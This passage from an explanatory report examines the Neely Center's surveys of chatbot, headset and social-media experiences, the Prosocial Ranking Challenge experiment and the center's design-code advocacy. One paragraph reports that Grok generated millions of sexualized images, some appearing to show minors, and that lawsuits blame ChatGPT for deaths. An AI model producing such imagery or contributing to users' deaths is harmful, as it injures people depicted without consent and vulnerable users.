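The Neely Center first asked about AI chatbots in spring 2023, in the same survey as the first wave of its social media index. That autumn it asked 9,936 adults a longer set of questions. Motyl, Jimmy Narang and Fast reported the results in *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences* (2024). In that survey, 18% of adults had used a chatbot, up from just over 10% in the spring. Two-thirds of users had tried one out of curiosity, and only 5% were looking for social connection.

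Respondents rated how useful and how harmful they found "AI applications such as ChatGPT, Bard, or Bing Chat", and explained both ratings in a sentence or two. Among users, 83% found the tools at least somewhat useful and 51% at least somewhat harmful, though only 11% chose "very" or "extremely" harmful. Their main worries were job losses, cheating at school and false information.

The Neely Center describes its AI index as a measure of positive and negative experiences, but the harm question asks for an opinion. Someone who has never had a bad exchange with ChatGPT can still call it harmful because students cheat with it. The 51% therefore isn't comparable to the 33% of X users who saw content bad for the world. The question also covers all chatbots at once, so it can't be used to compare one chatbot with another.

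These results are now mainly of historical interest. By February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the same survey of 5,119 people, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini, The Next Web (2026) reports. Pew also found that 40% of adults expected AI to make society worse, which is a prediction about the technology as a whole and, again, not a report of the respondents' own experience.

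No one appears to have published harm rates for chatbots that are comparable to those for social media. Researchers could survey enough users to produce them. In Pew's survey, 6% of adults had used Claude and 3% had used Character.ai, a service for talking with invented characters. A sample as large as the Neely Center's in 2023 would include roughly 600 Claude users and 300 Character.ai users, although fewer would have used them in the past month.

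Rates of harm among users would still leave out some of what worries the center most. Its January 2026 newsletter reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show minors. The people in such images may never have used Grok. The newsletter also mentions at least eight lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths. A survey of a few thousand users can't measure such deaths, because they are far too rare and the people who died can't respond.

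### Mixed-reality headsets

Mixed-reality devices add digital images to a person's view of the room or replace that view. The Neely Center launched an index to track users' experiences with these devices, as it does for social media and AI. A November 2023 post in Designing Tomorrow covered how many people used the devices, why they used them and how the public felt about the technology's future. As with chatbots, the center doesn't appear to have published the share of each device's users who report harm, or any newer wave of results. The center's announcement of its five-year Knight Foundation grant doesn't mention this index.

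## How were the results used to argue for design changes, and does the evidence support the argument?

In 2023, several news outlets cited the Neely survey as a reason for advertisers to be wary of Twitter, now X. The company's chief executive replied that more than 99% of the content people saw there was "healthy" and that only a small amount required enforcement. The Neely team answered in Designing Tomorrow that Twitter seemed to count any post as healthy if it didn't break the company's rules. Most of the content users had described as bad for the world would also count as healthy by that standard.

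Their examples included misogyny, mocking comments about people's bodies, misleading posts about a basketball final and "constant arguing between people". A few, such as posts glorifying violence, might well break a rule. But 23% of Twitter users had seen content in the past four weeks that they thought could increase hate, fear or anger between groups, and 17% had seen content they thought could make violence more likely. Both rates were much higher than on other platforms.

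Twitter also measured a share of the content people saw, whereas Neely measured a share of users. Someone who sees 100 posts a day would see 2,800 in four weeks, and if 1% of them were unhealthy, that would be 28 unhealthy posts. So even if everyone agreed on what "healthy" meant, Twitter's 99% could be accurate while nearly every user came across something harmful.

Lubin, Liu and colleagues, including Iyer, make a similar comparison for Meta in *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025). Facebook reported that 0.08% of content views were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment, while 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds said in a survey that someone had bullied them in the past week. Lubin and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that company rules miss much of what people experience. That may be true, but these numbers don't prove it. At a rate of 0.08%, someone who views 100 posts a day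 would see a violating post about every 12 days, so many users would see one in any given week. The 11% also appears to come from Instagram's survey, not from Facebook.

### From users' reports to platform design

The Neely team wanted to know why bad experiences were so much more common on Twitter than elsewhere. It suggested that the platform's norms, algorithm or design might encourage people to post content that causes them in order to gain attention. The team didn't expect bad experiences to fall to zero, and it did not want Twitter to remove most of the posts that users had complained about. People should be free to be mean or angry, the team wrote in Designing Tomorrow, and companies that enforce more rules will make more mistakes.

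The main proposed mechanism is engagement-based ranking. A feed that favors posts likely to attract clicks and comments will tend to favor whatever provokes a reaction. Someone who wants an audience can, without breaking any rules, pick out and post videos of crimes committed by members of one ethnic group, and the algorithm will spread them because people respond. Viewers may come to think such crimes are typical, and other users learn what gets attention.

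Fast (2025), in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update Issue 7*, adds a practical objection to relying on moderation. He argues that a company can't make the "right" decision about every kind of unacceptable content or catch all of it fairly and consistently. He accepts that some moderation is necessary, but thinks design changes do more because they affect behavior across the whole platform.

The argument for design changes has three parts: users report harm that rules don't cover, they report much more of it on some platforms than on others, and design causes a substantial part of that difference. The surveys directly support the first two. The third is a causal claim, which a survey of users can't establish by itself.

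### What the proposals would change

The Neely Center's main proposal is the Neely Design Code for Social Media, a list of nine recommendations that it presents as minimum standards for companies hosting online social interactions. According to USC Marshall, center scholars wrote the code with technologists, academics and civil society groups, using outside studies and evidence from companies' internal product work. Iyer has done much of the public advocacy for it. Motyl has contributed to the argument mostly by analyzing the survey results.

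Most of the recommendations give users more control or set more protective defaults. USC Marshall's *What If AI Came With a Nutrition Label?* describes them as covering privacy, time spent on a platform and the content people see. With more control, people can tell a platform what they want instead of leaving it to guess from their clicks. The guesses are often poor. In a leaked Facebook study that Lubin and colleagues cite, more than 70% of users reported seeing content they wanted to see less of, often within five minutes of starting to scroll.

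Defaults protect people who never open the settings menu. If strangers can't message a child unless someone changes a setting, the platform doesn't have to identify which strangers are dangerous. Iyer made a similar argument about Facebook groups where predators look for children. He said the design let "a small group of criminals" target others en masse, and that new policies would fail unless Meta changed the design. He has also proposed that people set broad preferences once, on their phones, and that every app follow them.

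By April 2025 the center was considering whether to add interoperability, which lets people move their data between services and use outside tools to manage their accounts. Interoperability could make it easier to leave a platform with a high rate of harm.

Lubin and colleagues instead propose a monitoring system for courts to use if social media companies lose or settle lawsuits over harm to children. Each company would keep a "universal holdout", a group of users who receive no product updates for six or twelve months. Comparing them with everyone else would show whether the updates, taken together, had made users' experiences better or worse. That comparison would provide causal evidence, which surveys like the Neely Center's lack. Outside researchers would also run similar surveys of users on several platforms.

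Motyl has also made a business case in Tech Policy Press, arguing that better experiences help a platform grow in the long term. Fast (2024), in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update Issue 6*, describes a similar argument in a Tech Policy Press article about the quality of news feeds before the 2024 election. In that argument, poor information drives users away, so platforms may eventually have a financial reason to improve it.

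The index offers some support for this. X had the highest rates of harm and lost many of its users, while Reddit, whose users increasingly reported learning something useful, grew. But two platforms are a very small sample, and people also left X for political reasons. Facebook had the second-highest rate of content that users considered bad for the world, yet it kept a huge audience, perhaps because people stay where their friends and relatives are. Managers whose bonuses depend on quarterly figures may also care little about losing users three years later.

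### Safety ratings, as for cars

Haidt and colleagues want public measurements of harm to pressure companies the way safety ratings pressured carmakers. Haidt and Hancock published a first version of the argument in *The Washington Post* in November 2026. In the 1950s, they write, few cars had seat belts, manufacturers feared that installing them would make cars look dangerous, and the government blamed drivers for crashes. Researchers then collected data on collisions and found that design caused some of the injuries. For example, a crash could drive a rigid steering column into the driver's chest. This evidence, campaigning and hearings in Congress helped to make seat belts compulsory in new cars under a 1968 law. Safety ratings later let buyers compare models, which gave manufacturers a reason to compete.

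The teenage survey would supply the equivalent data for social media. The comparison is good in that the early collision data, like the survey, came from ordinary use rather than a laboratory. Drivers also differed, and a fast car might have had more crashes because reckless people bought it. Researchers could still blame the steering column because they could trace particular injuries to it. Surveys about specific harms come closer to allowing this than the adult index does. A high rate of unwanted contact is a reason to look at who can message whom, whereas a high rate of "something that affected you negatively" could have almost any cause.

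In a modern crash test, engineers put the same dummy in every car and crash each car in the same way, but no survey can put the same user on every platform under the same conditions. So if platforms were rated by the share of users who report harm, a service would get a better rating for attracting people who rarely argue or for losing its unhappiest users. Choosing a safer platform is also harder than choosing a safer car, because a teenager who leaves Snapchat may lose touch with friends who stay.

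### Do platform differences and product changes show that design matters?

The large differences between platforms make it implausible that bad experiences simply follow from putting people online, but they don't isolate the effect of design. LinkedIn also uses an algorithm to order its feed, yet its users rarely report seeing content they consider bad for the world, so ranking by algorithm can't be enough to produce a high rate. People on LinkedIn post under their real names, often in front of colleagues and employers, and usually go there for work. Real names and the audience are partly design choices, while going there for work is a difference in purpose.

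Political differences between audiences don't fully explain the differences between platforms either. Fast reports that Motyl found that Discord's and Reddit's users both lean liberal. Yet Reddit is among the platforms where bad experiences tend to be more common, while Discord's users are among the least likely to see content they consider bad for the world.

Researchers could use the panel to compare the same person's answers about X and LinkedIn. That would control for differences between people, such as how easily they take offense, but not for differences in why a person uses each service.

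Comparing a platform with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because a platform's audience usually changes more slowly than its products. Motyl has suggested that Meta's decision to show people less political content reduced bad experiences. Facebook's rate of personal harm fell in the first year of the index, though the improvement didn't last. Over the same year, the rates fell further on Nextdoor, Reddit and TikTok, none of which Meta owns. If Facebook's rate would have fallen as much as theirs without Meta's decision, none of the improvement was due to that decision.

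The topics that respondents linked to their bad experiences would allow a better test. If showing less politics helped, political complaints on Facebook should have fallen more than complaints about crime or scams, and more than political complaints on other platforms. The overall rates can't show whether this happened.

Elon Musk cut staff and changed the product after buying X in October 2022. The first wave of the index began in March 2023, so it has no rate from before the purchase to compare with later ones, and the purchase can't serve as a natural experiment.

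### An experiment with the index's own questions

Experiments can separate the effect of a feed from differences in who uses it. Several earlier experiments changed feeds on Facebook and Instagram, for example by restoring chronological order or limiting reshared posts, and found no effect on polarization. But a ten-day experiment on Twitter reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. These studies mostly examined political attitudes rather than whether users had better experiences.

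Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, measured both. They recruited people who used Facebook, X or Reddit in Chrome on a computer and had them install an extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The software assigned each person at random to a control group or one of five new ranking systems. The experiment ran from August 2024 to February 2025, and the analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

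Participants answered the four Neely questions separately for each of the three platforms, about the past two weeks instead of the past four. Stray and colleagues combined all the answers into one index. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores normally vary. A negative number means worse experiences in the middle column and less polarization in the last.

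| Change to the feed | Neely questions combined | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts and comments up | −0.025, not significant | −0.015, not significant |
| Move constructive ones up and toxic ones down | −0.016, not significant | −0.042, significant |
| Replace some political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.064, significant | −0.020, not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.010, not significant | −0.011, not significant |
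| Add posts from 95 news outlets | −0.068, significant | −0.044, significant |
| All five together | −0.038, significant | −0.027, significant |

None of the five systems improved users' reported experiences, and two made them worse. The damage was small, since an effect of 0.038 standard deviations would be a change of less than two percentage points on a yes-or-no question to which 30% of people say yes. But the two harmful effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because each is nearly four times its standard error. Any benefit that went undetected is probably small too. At the favorable end of the 95% range, the best of the five systems would have improved experiences by only about 0.025 standard deviations, or roughly one percentage point on the same question.

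Stray and colleagues don't report separate effects for the four questions, so readers can't tell from the index whether participants saw more harmful content, learned less or had fewer meaningful connections. The project's earlier plan, *Dependent Variables*, would have revealed more because it used two groups, one combining learning with content bad for the world and the other combining connection with negative personal experiences. Stray and colleagues say they merged the groups because the Neely survey was designed as a single instrument. However, Motyl reports the four questions separately, and good and bad experiences on the platforms he studies often change independently.

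The experiment also found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. It found no effect on answers to a short question inside the feed about whether reading the platform that day made people angry, sad or disgusted, though the question received only 2,297 answers.

These results are evidence against the idea that almost any well-meant change to a feed will make users happier. They are a weaker test of the Neely Center's proposals, because none of the five systems gave users more control or changed who could contact them. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth aimed to inform people. The two that made experiences worse both inserted posts from accounts that participants hadn't chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may have found these posts unpleasant or missed the ones they replaced.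 Giving users more control would avoid that problem.

The design of the experiment probably also made the effects smaller. It changed feeds only on computers, while participants answered about each platform as a whole, including what they saw on their phones. It also changed what participants saw without changing other people's incentives to post. The Neely team's argument about Twitter depends heavily on the claim that people write divisive posts when the algorithm rewards them. Only a platform, or a regulator able to compel one, could test this by changing the ranking for everyone in a large community.

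The sample has limits too. Participants came mostly from market research companies, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably didn't bias the comparison. The effects might also differ among people who use social media only on their phones.

The results are mixed for the business case. Together, the five systems cut time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but raised it on X by 0.32, which is about a tenth of the average there. A company could therefore change its ranking without necessarily reducing the time people spend on its platform. But the experiment doesn't show that better experiences produce growth, because experiences didn't improve.

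### Who has used the surveys, and to what effect?

Most accounts of the surveys' influence come from the center itself. Fast reports that Iyer presented both the index and the design code at an event held by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on how to tell whether online safety measures work. Iyer also sits on Ofcom's academic panel, and the center gave the European Union formal advice on protecting minors. The Neely Center (2026) added that it had become an observer at the Global Online Safety Regulators Network and had advised regulators in Indonesia and Panama. These accounts show that the center had access to regulators, but not that any regulator decided anything differently.

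The claims about American states are more specific, but they concern the center's design work more than its survey results. Fast writes that the center's research informed the design recommendations in a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general. Minnesota had already passed a law requiring platforms to disclose the results of their experiments on users and how their algorithms prioritize content. These disclosures could eventually provide better evidence about design than any survey. *Advancing technological intelligence to improve the human-technology relationship*, a page from the Psychology of Technology Institute, credits a colleague with helping to pass the law but doesn't connect it to the index.

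California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. A federal judge upheld most of the law. Fast calls the ruling a victory for the center's approach and notes that briefs in the case cited the center's research. That research was about whether feed algorithms are a form of expression or merely perform a function, which matters for free speech law. The share of X's users who see harmful content is irrelevant to that question. The briefs came from outside parties, so their citations don't show what persuaded the judge.

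Other researchers have found the questions useful. Stray and colleagues used them in their experiment, though Stray is not fully independent, having also written with Iyer. Build Up, a peacebuilding organization that works with the center, drew on the Neely indices to study polarization in the feeds of several platforms. It estimated that the average Kenyan user of X may spend up to 21 minutes a day on posts attacking identity groups.

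The closest thing to a documented effect on a product involves Nextdoor. According to Lubin and colleagues, the survey's finding that Nextdoor produced a disproportionate number of bad experiences matched internal analyses and gave "internal advocates" evidence for arguing for changes. Iyer is a coauthor, so their account is not independent confirmation, and they don't say which changes the advocates wanted or whether Nextdoor made them. Fast says that several companies have used the design code, but he doesn't name the companies or the features they changed.
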